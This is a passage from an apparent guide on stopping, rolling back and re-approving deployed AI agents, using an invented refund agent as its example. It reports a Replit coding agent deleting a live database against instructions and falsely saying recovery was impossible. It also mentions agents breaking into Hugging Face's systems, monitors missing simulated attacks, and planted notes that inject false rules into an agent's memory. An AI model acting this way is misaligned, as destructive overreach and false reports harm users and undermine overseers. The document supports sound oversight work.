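The fallback also needs enough capacity. If the refund agent handles 1,000 tickets a week and the remaining staff can handle 300, the backlog grows by 700 tickets each week the agent is stopped. Managers will then be under pressure to restart the agent before anyone has fixed it. A company that plans to cut staff after introducing an agent should calculate this backlog first, because the cuts make the agent harder to stop.

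### Who may order a stop

Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Where a stop would have been possible, the technical means were usually missing for agents and physical machines, while with deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had the means to intervene but no clear authority. These figures are a rough guide because the database contains only reported incidents.

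More people should be able to stop an agent than to restart it, because a brief mistaken stop usually does less harm than a failure that continues. California's rules for oil refineries let any employee recommend a shutdown and give the qualified operator in charge the authority to order one. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's "Andon cord", which any production worker can pull to halt the line. For the refund agent, any staff member could pause a ticket, and the duty manager could disable the refund tool.

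Somebody on duty must also be able to order the widest stop. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at night, while the chief executive and head of security are asleep. The security team's leader shuts it down without asking them, because the company's plan allows it.

People often don't stop something even when they have the authority to. Perez cites a finding that pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it. In February 2026, a man was trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes and died ten days later. Riders passed him while he was trapped, and none of them pressed the marked stop button.

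One way to reduce hesitation is to make stopping the default. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company pages its safety, security and research teams when its monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Such defaults are practical only if false alarms are rare.

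For long-running tasks, OpenAI has also built a monitor that pauses one session and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. This causes little disruption, but it leaves the decision to the person who most wants the task finished. A user can reasonably judge a risk to their own files, but someone independent should decide when the risk falls on other people.

### How much harm does a stop prevent?

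A stop works only if someone or something detects the failure, someone acts in time, and the action contains it. Suppose monitors detect 90% of failures, staff act in time on 80% of those, and 90% of these actions succeed. The company then contains

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648

or about 65% of failures, and about 35% remain uncontained. The slowest stage is the best one to improve here. Perfect detection would still leave 28% uncontained, while raising timely action from 80% to 95% would leave 23%.

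Detection may be much worse than 90%, especially for behaviour that is hard to spot. Axios reports a test of Anthropic's monitoring for its Claude Opus 4.6 model on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed the same half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. If detection were 50% and the other two rates were unchanged, 64% of failures would remain uncontained.

Containing 65% of failures does not necessarily reduce harm by 65%. For the two to match:

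- Each rate must apply to the failures that passed the stage before. A failure at night may be both harder to detect and slower to reach someone, so rates measured separately can give the wrong product.
- Contained failures must be as harmful, on average, as the others would be if nobody intervened.
- Containment must prevent all of the harm. If half the damage occurs before the stop takes effect, the reduction is only about 32%.
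- Nothing else would have prevented the harm, and the stops must cause none themselves.

Differences in severity can matter most. Suppose 90 failures would cost £10 each and ten would cost £1,000 each, for a total of £10,900. If the company contains 63 of the small failures and two of the large ones, it has contained 65% of the failures but prevented only 24% of the damage (£2,630).

### What a drill should measure

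A company can measure the last two stages by practising. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends at least one tabletop exercise a year, in which staff talk through an invented incident. It also recommends at least one containment action that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause. An hour may be acceptable for the refund agent if the payment provider caps its refunds at £400 an hour, but it is too long if the agent is disclosing addresses.

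A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to stop the agent. The company should also stop the agent for real, at a quiet time or on a realistic copy, to find problems the exercise can't reveal, such as a revoked key that still works.

The most useful measurement is the time from the alert to the agent's last action that takes effect. Suppose the duty manager disables the refund tool six minutes after the alert, but a queued job keeps paying refunds for another 64 minutes. The dashboard may show a six-minute stop, but the agent's refunds actually stop after 70 minutes. At £400 an hour, the possible loss is about £467 instead of £40. The people running the drill should also record whether the logs survived, whether the fallback handled the work, and when affected people heard about the problem.

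Some drills should be unannounced and begin with an ambiguous alarm. Perez recounts that in 2014, control-room staff at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas saw high-pressure alarms and attributed them to a familiar problem. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Practice on obvious emergencies would not have prepared the staff for such ambiguous alarms.

A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. Ten in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, by the same calculation as for clean test runs.

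### Restarting is a separate decision

The evidence that justifies a stop is often incomplete. Someone may stop an agent after one bad refund without knowing the cause, which will still be there if the agent restarts. Before restarting it, the company needs evidence that the fault is gone, and a named person has to decide whether that evidence is good enough.

The 737 MAX shows how this can work. The US regulator grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the order 20 months later and required specific corrections to each aircraft before that aircraft could fly again. Perez points out that the order set no return date, so the return depended on proof that the risk had been removed.

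After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused a broad class of its own research and then restarted it in steps. OpenAI says it checked each workload individually to see whether it could safely resume. It held back its largest planned training run of this kind for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

O'Brien and colleagues want extensive tests before a model returns, ideally with outside testers, and a very strict standard if the model has shown that it could cause a catastrophe. They also advise developers to include exceptions in contracts that guarantee customers a minimum level of service, because a developer might otherwise restart a dangerous model to meet the guarantee. Microsoft recommends a watch period after the restart, with criteria for ending it, since one passed test could be luck.

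Restarting from a saved state can also leave an agent relying on safety checks that no longer apply. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that removes malware from a software project, scans the result and records that it is clean. If a recovery then restores the project files from before the clean-up but keeps the agent's later record, the agent may release the infected files as verified, even though the scan covered only the cleaned version. Staff therefore have to repeat the safety checks on the exact combination of files, memory and settings that will run.

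## What can be rolled back, and what cannot?

After a company stops an agent, it still has to deal with the agent's faulty setup and whatever the agent has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats these as separate problems. The agent's context (the information it has accumulated) is data, so an operator can always cut it back to an earlier point, but cannot always undo the agent's effects on the outside world. Researchers have given both problems little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offer any way to roll back.

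### What a restore point contains

A restore point is a saved state that the company can return to. It has to cover the whole configured system, not just the model. The table lists the refund agent's layers, including caches, the workspace and outside effects.

| Layer | What to save | Fault that could remain if the company restores only the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, settings and hosting service | Not applicable |
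| Prompt | Full text of instructions, procedures and reply templates | An instruction to pay before checking the return |
| Tools and permissions | Tool code and descriptions, spending limits, list of access rights | A refund tool that accepts any amount |
| Retrieved data | Dated copy of the documents and their search index | A planted note on a help page |
| Memory | Dated copy of the agent's stored notes, with the origin of each | A false note about the refund policy |
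| Caches (temporary copies kept for speed) | Usually nothing, since staff can clear and rebuild them | A stored answer based on the faulty help page |
| Workspace | Files, open tasks and queued jobs | A half-finished list of refunds to pay |
| Outside effects | A ledger of every action and its result, since no copy can reverse them | Refunds already paid and emails already sent |

Suppose the company updates the model on Monday. On Tuesday, a planted note in a ticket leads the agent to save to its memory a false rule that late orders qualify for a double refund. The agent starts issuing double refunds, and the engineers blame the update because it is the most recent change they know of. They restore the old model, but the false rule is still in the agent's memory, so the double refunds continue.

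Engineers can find the faulty layer by restoring one layer at a time on a test copy and rerunning the failing case. If there is no time for this during an incident, they can restore all the layers to the same point in time. This is quicker and avoids mixing versions that have never run together, but it also discards good changes.

The company should not restore permissions that someone has revoked since the restore point, or return the ledger of outside effects to its old state. *Always-On Agents* warns that a recovery can grant a revoked permission again, which would give a stolen key its access back. If the ledger is rolled back with the memory, the company loses its record of which refunds it has paid since the restore point.

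### When restoring destroys later work

Restoring the old state exactly sometimes takes more than a copy of it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions: the copy must be complete, whoever is undoing the change must already have the authority to write the old state back, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup of a web page meets the first condition, but if the agent published a customer's address there, readers who saw it will still know it after the page is restored.

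Other people may have changed the same data since the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a text file, added a colleague's later edit to a different paragraph, and then tried three ways of undoing the first edit. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A more cautious method, which restores a file only if nobody has changed it since, left all four unchanged for a person to resolve. A method that merges the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in all four. When both edits were on the same line, the merging method also left the decision to a person.

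Databases have the same problem. In another test, the agent created a table and someone else later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but it also deleted the other person's row. A check that compared only the states before and after would not have detected the loss. These were small, hand-picked cases with no simultaneous edits, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

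Undoing the refund agent's work by restoring the whole customer database to Monday would also erase Tuesday's new orders and address changes. It is usually better to reverse only what the agent changed, and to leave to staff any record that someone else has edited since.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. According to his posts on X at the time, the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

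Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. He pointed out that Replit had backups and a one-click way to restore a project. The company also began to separate development databases from live ones, to stop agents working on the code from reaching live data.

The agent's claim about recovery was false, and Lemkin could have lost the data by believing it. A language model can make confident statements about backups it has not checked. An agent could also wrongly report a successful restoration, leading staff to delete the last good copy. Staff therefore need to check the backup system themselves and practise restoring from it, because an untested backup may be incomplete. The agent's own credentials should not allow it to delete backups.

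### Grading actions by reversibility

Before release, a company can identify which actions it could reverse and require approval for the rest. The Agent Reliability Profile describes in words how reversible each of its twelve action classes is. In R-BED, Srivastava uses four classes: R0 for no external effect, R1 for automatically reversible, R2 for reversible only with effort or compensation, and R3 for irreversible. Neither framework refers to the other's grades, so the matches in the last column below are approximate.

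| Action class | Example | Reversibility in the Profile | Likely R-BED class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or retrieve | Look up an order | Not applicable | R0 |
| Analyse or compute | Calculate the amount owed | Not applicable | R0 |
| Draft for a person | Write a reply for staff to send | Fully reversible | R0 |
| Recommend or route | Pass a ticket to another team | Fully reversible | R1 |
| Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible | R1 |
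| Submit or commit internally | Close a case | Semi-reversible | R1 or R2 |
| Communicate externally | Email a customer | Hard to reverse | R3 |
| Transact within bounds | Place a hold on a card | Partially reversible | R2 |
| Move funds | Pay a refund | Irreversible | R2 or R3 |
| File with a regulator | Submit a suspicious-activity report | Irreversible, with legal effect | R3 |
| Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible and risk-amplifying | R2 or R3 |
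| Delegate or create agents | Give another agent credentials | Amplifying | Depends on what the other agent does |

The two scales differ most on money. "Irreversible" is a sensible default for a bank wire, but R2 may be a better rating for a £40 refund to a regular customer. If the customer has closed the account and can't be reached, the same refund is R3. An access right is easy to withdraw, but that does not undo what someone has already done with it.

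Waghmare and Sufi use a third scale, from R0 to R4, on which R3 means hard to recover and only R4 means irreversible. An action that the software does not recognise counts as irreversible until someone classifies it, which is a safe default. Because the scales differ, a company that buys tools from several suppliers has to check which scale a label comes from.

Even with written definitions, people may grade the same tool differently. Sufi reviewed a sample of the paper's tool classifications, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system suggested, and agreed with the original label for only 75 of 148. Sufi gave 67 of the others a less reversible grade. Many of the differences depended on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change. The share is not a general error rate, because it comes from one reviewer who had helped write the paper. But it suggests that a label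 alone is not enough. "R2, if staff contact the customer within 14 days" is more useful than "R2" because somebody can check the condition.

### Compensating actions in reverse order

Database researchers worked out how to combine compensating actions in the 1980s and called the result a saga. Suppose an agent has completed steps *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ when the next one fails, and each completed step *a*ᵢ has an offsetting step *c*ᵢ. The system then carries out

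*c*ₙ, *c*ₙ₋₁, …, *c*₁

Steps are undone in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the agent saved a new address and then sent a replacement product to it, the company should recall the parcel before deleting the address, because the courier may need it. Undoing steps this way requires a record of what the agent did. *SagaLLM* (2025) saves each step's inputs, outputs and context so that it can determine what to offset, even many steps later. *POLAR* (2026) describes another system, STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions.

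A programmer cannot write this sequence in advance for an agent that chooses its own steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves recovery out of the agent's reasoning and into software that records every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it if the problem seems temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally offsets the completed steps in reverse order. To find the tool that offsets a step, it checks the developer's settings, then the original tool's description, and asks a language model if neither names one.

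Two of the software's rules would be risky for payments. If a compensating action fails, the software returns an error for the user and ends the rollback, so the effects of any earlier steps remain. If it finds no compensating action for a step, it treats the step as having had no side effects, which Perera and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. That assumption is wrong for an email that contains someone else's address. Sending the email has a side effect, but there is no compensating action because nobody can take the email back.

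A safer rule for the refund agent is to pause the task when a compensating action fails, list what remains to be undone, and pass the list to someone with the authority to finish the job. Staff may be able to offset straight away any earlier steps that don't depend on the failed one. Where no compensating action exists, the company should treat the original step as irreversible, require approval for it, and place it as late in the task as possible. If the agent emails the customer only after the payment has gone through, it won't have to send a correction when a payment fails.

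Compensation fails more often as tasks get longer. If each compensating action works 95% of the time and failures are independent, five actions will all work 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Tests with agents were less encouraging. In one of Perera and colleagues' tests, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the system always rejected the third booking, so the agent had to cancel the first two. Their software rolled back cleanly in two of three runs. An ordinary agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. When they repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a more advanced model, their software also failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to compare models, but they show that a stronger model does not guarantee a clean rollback.

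*Atomix* (2026) tested a system that combines retries, compensation and protection against duplicates on 30 simulated shop tasks. With a 30% fault rate, 57% of the tasks ended successfully with no leftovers or duplicates, and 43% did not. The paper also tested seven alternatives, and the six with reported results at this fault rate had success rates between 0% and 7%.

### A refund paid just before the rollback

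The worst time to restore an agent is just after it has paid someone. In this invented example, the company owes a customer £40.

| Time | Event | Agent's memory | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The company saves a restore point | No refund yet | £0 |
| 14:02 | The agent requests the refund and the provider pays it | Refund paid | £40 |
| 14:05 | Staff restore the agent to its 14:00 state | No refund yet | £40 |
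| 14:10 | The agent finds the ticket open and requests the refund again | Refund paid | £80 |

The agent's action at 14:10 is reasonable given what is in its memory. A duplicate payment can also happen without a rollback. If the provider pays but its confirmation gets lost, the agent sees an error and tries again.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested lost confirmations in twelve simulated business workflows, including payments. Two small models completed about 84% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the service made the change but its confirmation never arrived, simply retrying duplicated an effect in 53% of trials. The rate was 58% for two newer commercial models.

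The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended payment, which the provider stores with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the stored result instead of paying again. This works only if the provider checks the key, and just three of the twelve services did. For the commercial models, adding keys to the requests raised successful recovery from 21% to 33%. When Sah and colleagues made all twelve services check keys, recovery rose to 97% and duplicates disappeared.

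Real payment systems can lack protection against duplicate charges. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a draft protocol in which a retry after a lost response could count the same charge twice. Another protocol required a key on its ordinary web interface but not on its interface for agents.

The key also has to stay the same after a rollback, so the model should not invent it. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) let a small model create keys for its own operations in 17 recovery attempts. Harm occurred in six attempts without the keys and in five with them, which is not a detectable difference. When the model repeated an operation, it tended to create a new key, so the software treated the repeat as a new request.

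Deriving the key from the content of the request avoids this but can block legitimate requests. If a customer returns two identical £15 mugs from one order at different times, the two refund requests may look the same, and the provider would block the second. Trofimov and Novikov checked this idea against 30 recorded recoveries that had caused harm. A key based on content would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of them. But across the recordings it would also have matched necessary actions in 30 episodes, such as putting a product back into a cart that the agent had emptied.

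For the refund agent, the key should come from a record outside the restored state, such as the number that the returns system gives each returned item. Each mug then has its own key, and the key survives the rollback. The provider must also keep each key long enough to cover the rollback. If it deletes keys after 24 hours and staff restore the agent to a state from two days earlier, the agent could pay old refunds a second time.

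Before restarting the agent, staff should therefore compare its open tickets with the provider's ledger:

- If the provider has paid and the company owed the money, staff keep the payment and add it to the agent's restored records.
- If the provider has paid but the company did not owe the money, staff try to recover it, or write it off if recovery would cost more than the refund.
- If the provider has not paid, the agent can request the refund again with the original key.
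- If the provider cannot tell, the ticket waits.

Staff should not automatically reverse everything a faulty version did. Most of the refunds it issued may have been correct, and taking them back would harm customers who were entitled to them.

### When a task fails halfway

Keys prevent repeated payments, but they don't help much when the agent has completed only part of a task. Sah and colleagues tested the two commercial models with faults at different moments. Retrying worked in 78% of cases when the fault came before any change. On four workflows with several parts, where the fault came in the middle of a change, retrying never worked, with or without keys. Checking first what had already happened raised the figure to 26%, but every success came from a single workflow, in which the agent could see which part was complete and had a permitted way to finish the rest.

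Trofimov and Novikov studied failures that arose naturally in recordings of agents that write code to operate simulated apps. A piece of code might put a product in a cart and save an address, then fail when it tries to place the order. The agent sees the error, rewrites the code and runs it again. The recovery caused harm in 30 of the 143 such cases with a clear outcome. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a rate of about 25% (95% interval: 16% to 34%).

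Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an earlier effect. Four deleted something unrelated to the failure, such as the contents of a cart the user had filled earlier, and six made a new error, such as ordering the wrong product. In all 30, the harm remained at the end of the run. A monitor that looks only for repeated actions would miss the deletions and the wrong orders, so monitoring also has to compare the result with what the user asked for.

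The 25% may not apply to current agents, because most of the recordings are of older models (only 9 of the 200 sampled episodes used models from 2026) and nearly all of the confirmed cases involve one shopping app.

### Choosing the version to restore

The version before the current one may contain the same fault. Suppose version 5 of the prompt introduced an error that staff notice only after the release of version 8. Restoring version 7 would not remove it. To find a version without the fault, the company has to rerun the failing cases on older versions, several times each. A fault that appears in 20% of runs has about a 96% chance of showing up at least once in 14 runs. The older version may also lack an unrelated security fix that the company added later.

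The old version also has to work with current data and tools. An old prompt might call a refund tool that engineers have since renamed, or leave out a field that the order database now requires. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers check this before an upgrade. In the system it describes, a new version needs a working rollback path, which means the old version must still load, the fallbacks must work, and the monitors must detect failures.

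The tests used a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects, so the results may not carry over to language-model agents. They included 42 upgrades, 24 of which contained deliberate faults, and compared three approaches: never upgrading, installing every upgrade immediately, and a staged process. The staged process checked each upgrade for compatibility, tested it in isolation, ran it alongside the old version without giving it control of the arm, then activated it with monitoring and rolled it back if necessary.

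The compatibility checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty upgrades and none of the 18 good ones. Over six rounds of upgrades, repeated 15 times, immediate installation led to unsafe activations in 60% of cases in the final round, while the staged process had none. But the staged process kept only about a quarter of the average gain in task success. The arm succeeded at 65.5% of tasks without upgrades, 67.4% with staged upgrades and 72.9% with immediate ones. Qin and colleagues describe the loss as modest. The results varied so much between repetitions that the difference in success could be chance.

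To test rollback, the researchers activated upgrades and then disturbed the simulated arm with sensor noise, delays and unfamiliar object positions. Rollback restored a safe, working state in 79.6% of attempts, across five repetitions of 48 attempts each. About one in five attempts failed, even though the researchers had designed the system for rollback and the arm had no payments or emails to offset. They estimate that the success rate would have been 58% without the advance check on recovery, but they calculated this from earlier recordings instead of rerunning the experiment.

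### Agents that must go back together

Agents that work together may need to be rolled back at the same time. Suppose the refund agent passes approved returns to a warehouse agent, and an update changed amounts from pounds to pence in both. If the company restores only the refund agent, it sends "40" for £40 and the warehouse agent reads it as 40 pence. Staff have to pause both agents, restore matching versions, and deal with messages already in transit. The warehouse agent may also have acted on wrong information, for example by reselling a product that the customer never sent back.

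The company needs a record of how its agents are connected to know which ones belong together. Hsu and colleagues' description of a deployment covers how its agents communicate, which of them may delegate tasks, and how credentials pass between them. They also warn that when agents are built on a shared platform, one faulty tool or overly broad access-rights template can affect every agent at once. In that case, the company has to repair or restore the shared part, because restoring the agents one by one would leave the fault in place.

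### When the old model no longer exists

A company that rents its model cannot roll back to a version that the supplier has withdrawn. OpenAI could reverse an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because, unlike its customers, it controlled both versions. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report that the median time from release to retirement was about 16 months, with a range of about 4 to 40 months, for 22 models that three providers had retired or scheduled for retirement. Retirement dates for the same model can also differ between services. Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own services in February 2026, while Google Cloud set a later date.

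A supplier's recommended replacement may behave differently from the original model. Ku and Siddiqui compared recorded decisions on the same 50 cases by Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq recommends as a replacement. The replacement reversed 19 decisions, 18 of them from approval to refusal, and approvals fell from 23 to 6. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since repeated runs of the same model changed the decision in only about 2% of cases. But the two models ran with different settings, which may account for part of the difference, and the researchers made this comparison only after the data were available.

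If a refund agent changed this much, it could refuse many valid claims. The company should therefore test a replacement model as a new version, even if the supplier calls it the successor. It should also record the retirement date of every model it might restore and prepare another fallback before that date. This could be a second model that the company has already tested, or a model with downloadable weights that it can run itself. If neither is good enough to pay refunds, human staff should do it.

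## When should an approval expire, and which changes require new tests?

A company that replaces a retired model no longer runs the configured system it approved. Other changes are easier to overlook. Customers may start asking about a new product, an editor may add a paragraph to a help page, or the supplier may adjust the model without telling anyone. An approval therefore needs three kinds of limit:

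- A review date is the day by which someone must check whether the approval still fits the agent. The agent keeps running in the meantime.
- An expiry date ends the permission to operate unless someone has renewed it.
- A rerun trigger is a change or event after which the company must repeat earlier tests before relying on them again, whatever the date.

Suppose the refund agent has a 90-day approval and the company changes its model on day 2. If the approval had only an expiry date, the agent could run for another 88 days under an approval based on tests of a different model. A rerun trigger prevents this, but only if somebody notices the change. When nobody does, the expiry date limits how long the company relies on the old tests. The review date leaves time to repeat the tests before the approval expires. If they take three weeks and staff don't think of them until the day before expiry,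 the company has to either stop a useful agent or renew its approval without new test results.

In R-BED, Srivastava also gives each piece of evidence its own review date and, optionally, an expiry date. After the review date, a claim can stay supported only until a stated deadline for retesting, and nobody may use it to give the agent more authority. Once the evidence expires, the claim becomes unresolved, which rules out Deploy if the harm is severe or irreversible.

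### Approval that lapses unless somebody renews it

An approval can last until someone withdraws it, or expire unless someone renews it. The choice matters most when managers forget a review. If a company has 20 agents and its managers overlook one review in ten, two agents miss their review. Those two keep running unchecked if their approvals last until withdrawn, but if the approvals expire, the agents stop and customers or staff soon notice.

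For an agent that can pay refunds, the better default is an approval that lapses unless it is renewed. Stopping the agent has drawbacks, especially if the fallback is weak, but the company can see a lapse coming and prepare for it. An approval that lasts until someone withdraws it may be good enough for an agent that only searches public help pages, because a missed review there does little harm.

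In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues suggest revoking every Agent Reliability Profile after a fixed number of days unless someone asserts or validates it again with fresh information. Validating it again means running tests, but asserting it again may only mean that the owner signs the same claim. If a company accepts signatures alone, it can keep renewing an approval without new tests until someone withdraws it.

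Short approvals make managers more likely to renew by reflex, like the staff who click through refund proposals. A manager responsible for 20 agents has to sign about 240 renewals a year if approvals last 30 days, compared with about 40 if they last 180 days. The company can watch for reflexive approval by recording how often a renewal review leads to a refusal, a narrower scope or a new test.

An expiry date also needs to be enforced, because the agent will otherwise keep running after the date passes. Hsu and colleagues list time-limited credentials as one control. If the refund tool's credential expires on the same day as the approval, the agent cannot pay refunds after that date, even if everyone has forgotten about it. The company can stop the agent from accepting new tickets a day earlier to avoid leaving customers with half-finished refunds.

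### How long should an approval last?

R-BED sets maximum periods according to risk. It sorts the ways an agent could cause harm into four monitoring tiers, which are unrelated to the Profile's autonomy tiers.

| Monitoring tier | Automated check of signals | Human review | Retest of controls | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest priority) | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| 2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
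| 3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Every six months | 365 days |
| 4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

A serious harm belongs in tier 1 if there is no good evidence that the controls against it work, if the evidence is out of date or incomplete, or if the harm could occur before anyone detects it. It moves to tier 2 when the controls are verified, the evidence is current and the harm would be detected quickly. A company can therefore get a longer approval by testing its controls.

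For the refund agent, disclosing another customer's data is a moderate but irreversible harm. With verified controls, it belongs in tier 2, so an approval could last at most 180 days. But read literally, the rules would put the same harm in tier 3 if the controls were weak and few customers were exposed, so the less safe agent could have the longer approval. Srivastava probably did not intend this, since the rule for irreversible harms is that they should never fall below tier 2. A company that adopts the tiers should state this minimum separately.

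An approval also cannot outlast the evidence it depends on:

*approval expiry* ≤ min(*decision date* + *tier maximum*, *earliest expiry of the evidence*)

Suppose the company approves the refund agent on 1 March for the full 180 days, which would end on 28 August. If the test of the authorisation service expires on 30 June, the approval must end by then. The company can extend it by repeating that one test if the rest of the evidence is still current. This rule prevents a team from using a January test to support one approval after another. But R-BED makes the expiry date for evidence optional, so a team could avoid the limit by leaving it blank. The company should require an expiry date for every test that supports the approval.

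Srivastava calls these periods illustrative defaults and does not derive them from data. Hsu and colleagues suggest that approvals last one month in both of their worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that reviews financial-crime alerts, although a person approves the important actions of both. The refund agent's pilot also had a 30-day limit. Nobody has shown that one month is safer than six, or that the difference justifies the extra work.

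### Which changes should trigger new tests?

The table lists triggers for the refund agent, with invented examples.

| Trigger | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the version in use | Every test that depends on what the model writes |
| Prompt | A new rule covers late deliveries | Refund decisions and planted notes |
| Tool | The refund tool can now issue store credit | Forced over-limit requests, including store credit |
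| Permission | The refund limit rises from £50 to £100 | The authorisation service and the cap on hourly losses |
| Data | Another firm's manuals join the help pages | Planted notes in the new manuals |
| Memory | The agent starts keeping notes between tickets | Whether one customer's ticket can affect another's refund |
| Safeguard | Engineers replace the authorisation service | Forced over-limit requests and monitoring drills |
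| Users | Business customers gain access | Account access where several people share an account |
| Purpose | The agent starts handling injury claims | All tests, followed by a new release decision |
| Incident | The agent refunds the wrong customer | The test that should have caught the fault, plus a new case based on it |
| Failed drill | An alert reaches nobody | The drill, and every claim that relies on the alert |
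| New attack finding | Researchers publish a new way to hide instructions | Planted notes rewritten in that way |

An incident, a failed drill or a new attack finding shows that the company's tests missed something, even if the agent has not changed since it was tested. R-BED therefore requires at least one change to the tests or evidence after a failure before anyone can record the lesson as learned. For severe or irreversible harm, someone outside the team that made the repair must verify it.

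Hsu and colleagues attach a machine-readable invalidation list to each Profile. A Profile normally becomes void if the agent moves into a new domain, gains a class of action with greater consequences or loses a critical control. It also becomes void if the agent gains new access or new routes for delegating tasks to other agents, or if a change to the model or surrounding software could alter tested behaviour. In their example, a supplier releases a new model for a bank's payments agent. The change matches an entry on the list, so the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and the committee in charge sees this the same day.

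This works less well when many agents share a platform. BNY, a large US bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one. Hsu and colleagues propose a separate Profile for the platform. A material change to the platform would void that Profile and every agent Profile that relies on it. If each small update voided thousands of Profiles, nobody could repeat all the tests, and people would soon ignore the rule. Hsu and colleagues therefore want platforms to track which agents use which components, so that an update voids only the Profiles that depend directly on the changed component.

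### From a change to the tests it affects

R-BED applies the same idea to the evidence about a single agent. Each test result has a dependency record, which lists the components that the result depends on and classifies each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, someone also classifies the change as a patch, a minor change or a major change. The two classifications together determine what happens to the evidence:

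| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

If a change has no effect on the evidence, the company only records the change. If the evidence needs a review, a person confirms that it still holds. If it needs a retest, it can support the existing approval until a stated deadline but cannot support any new decision. If it is invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved immediately. In the last two cases, whoever approved the agent has to reconsider the approval. The record-keeping software can show that a decision is due, but it does not make the decision.

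If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest. Otherwise, a team could keep its evidence valid without retesting by leaving the record empty. Srivastava's list of components covers the configured system but omits its users and purpose, so a company should add both.

The next table shows how four changes would affect Srivastava's evidence for the refund agent.

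| Change | Test of over-limit refunds | Test of account access | Monitoring drill | Drill on detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to the prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change to the control on account queries | No effect | Retest | No effect | No effect |
| Minor model update | Retest | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Major model change | Invalid | Retest | Review | No effect |

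After a major model change, the claim that the server rejects over-limit refunds becomes unresolved, and the company has to reconsider the approval. The drill on detection delay remains valid because it doesn't depend on the model. The company saves work by repeating only the tests that the change could affect.

The result is only as reliable as the classifications, which Srivastava describes as assumptions in this example. Classifying the claim about over-limit refunds as critically dependent on the model seems too strict, because the claim concerns the server. However, a more capable model might find a way around the server that the testers never tried. Retesting seems sensible after a switch to such a model, but calling the old evidence invalid may overstate the problem.

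Classifying changes by size can also be too lenient. Changing "the agent may refund late orders" to "the agent must refund late orders" replaces one word but could double the number of refunds. The test of over-limit refunds would not need repeating, but a weekly sample of ordinary refunds taken before the edit would no longer describe the agent. A supplier's version number is equally unreliable, since it may reflect how much work went into an update rather than how much the agent's decisions will change. Hsu and colleagues list deciding which changes need a full evaluation, and which need only a limited retest, as an open research problem.

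### Small changes that add up

Suppose the company edits the prompt thirty times in three months, and each edit counts as a patch. Under the change table, none of these edits would trigger even a review of evidence with a relevant dependency on the prompt. If each edit had a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Srivastava leaves this problem open and advises organisations to set their own limit on accumulated changes.

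To catch small changes that add up, a company can compare each new version with the last one it fully tested rather than the one just before it. Suppose ten edits each raise the share of refund claims that the agent approves by one percentage point, taking it from 70% in the tested version to 80%. If the company tolerates a difference of two points, the third edit exceeds the limit when compared with the tested version, but none of the ten does when compared with its predecessor.

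This comparison catches only changes in what the company measures, so the company should also repeat the full tests after a fixed number of patches, such as ten. The number is arbitrary, but the rule is easy to enforce, and a team can't avoid it by describing every change as small.

### Changes the supplier does not announce

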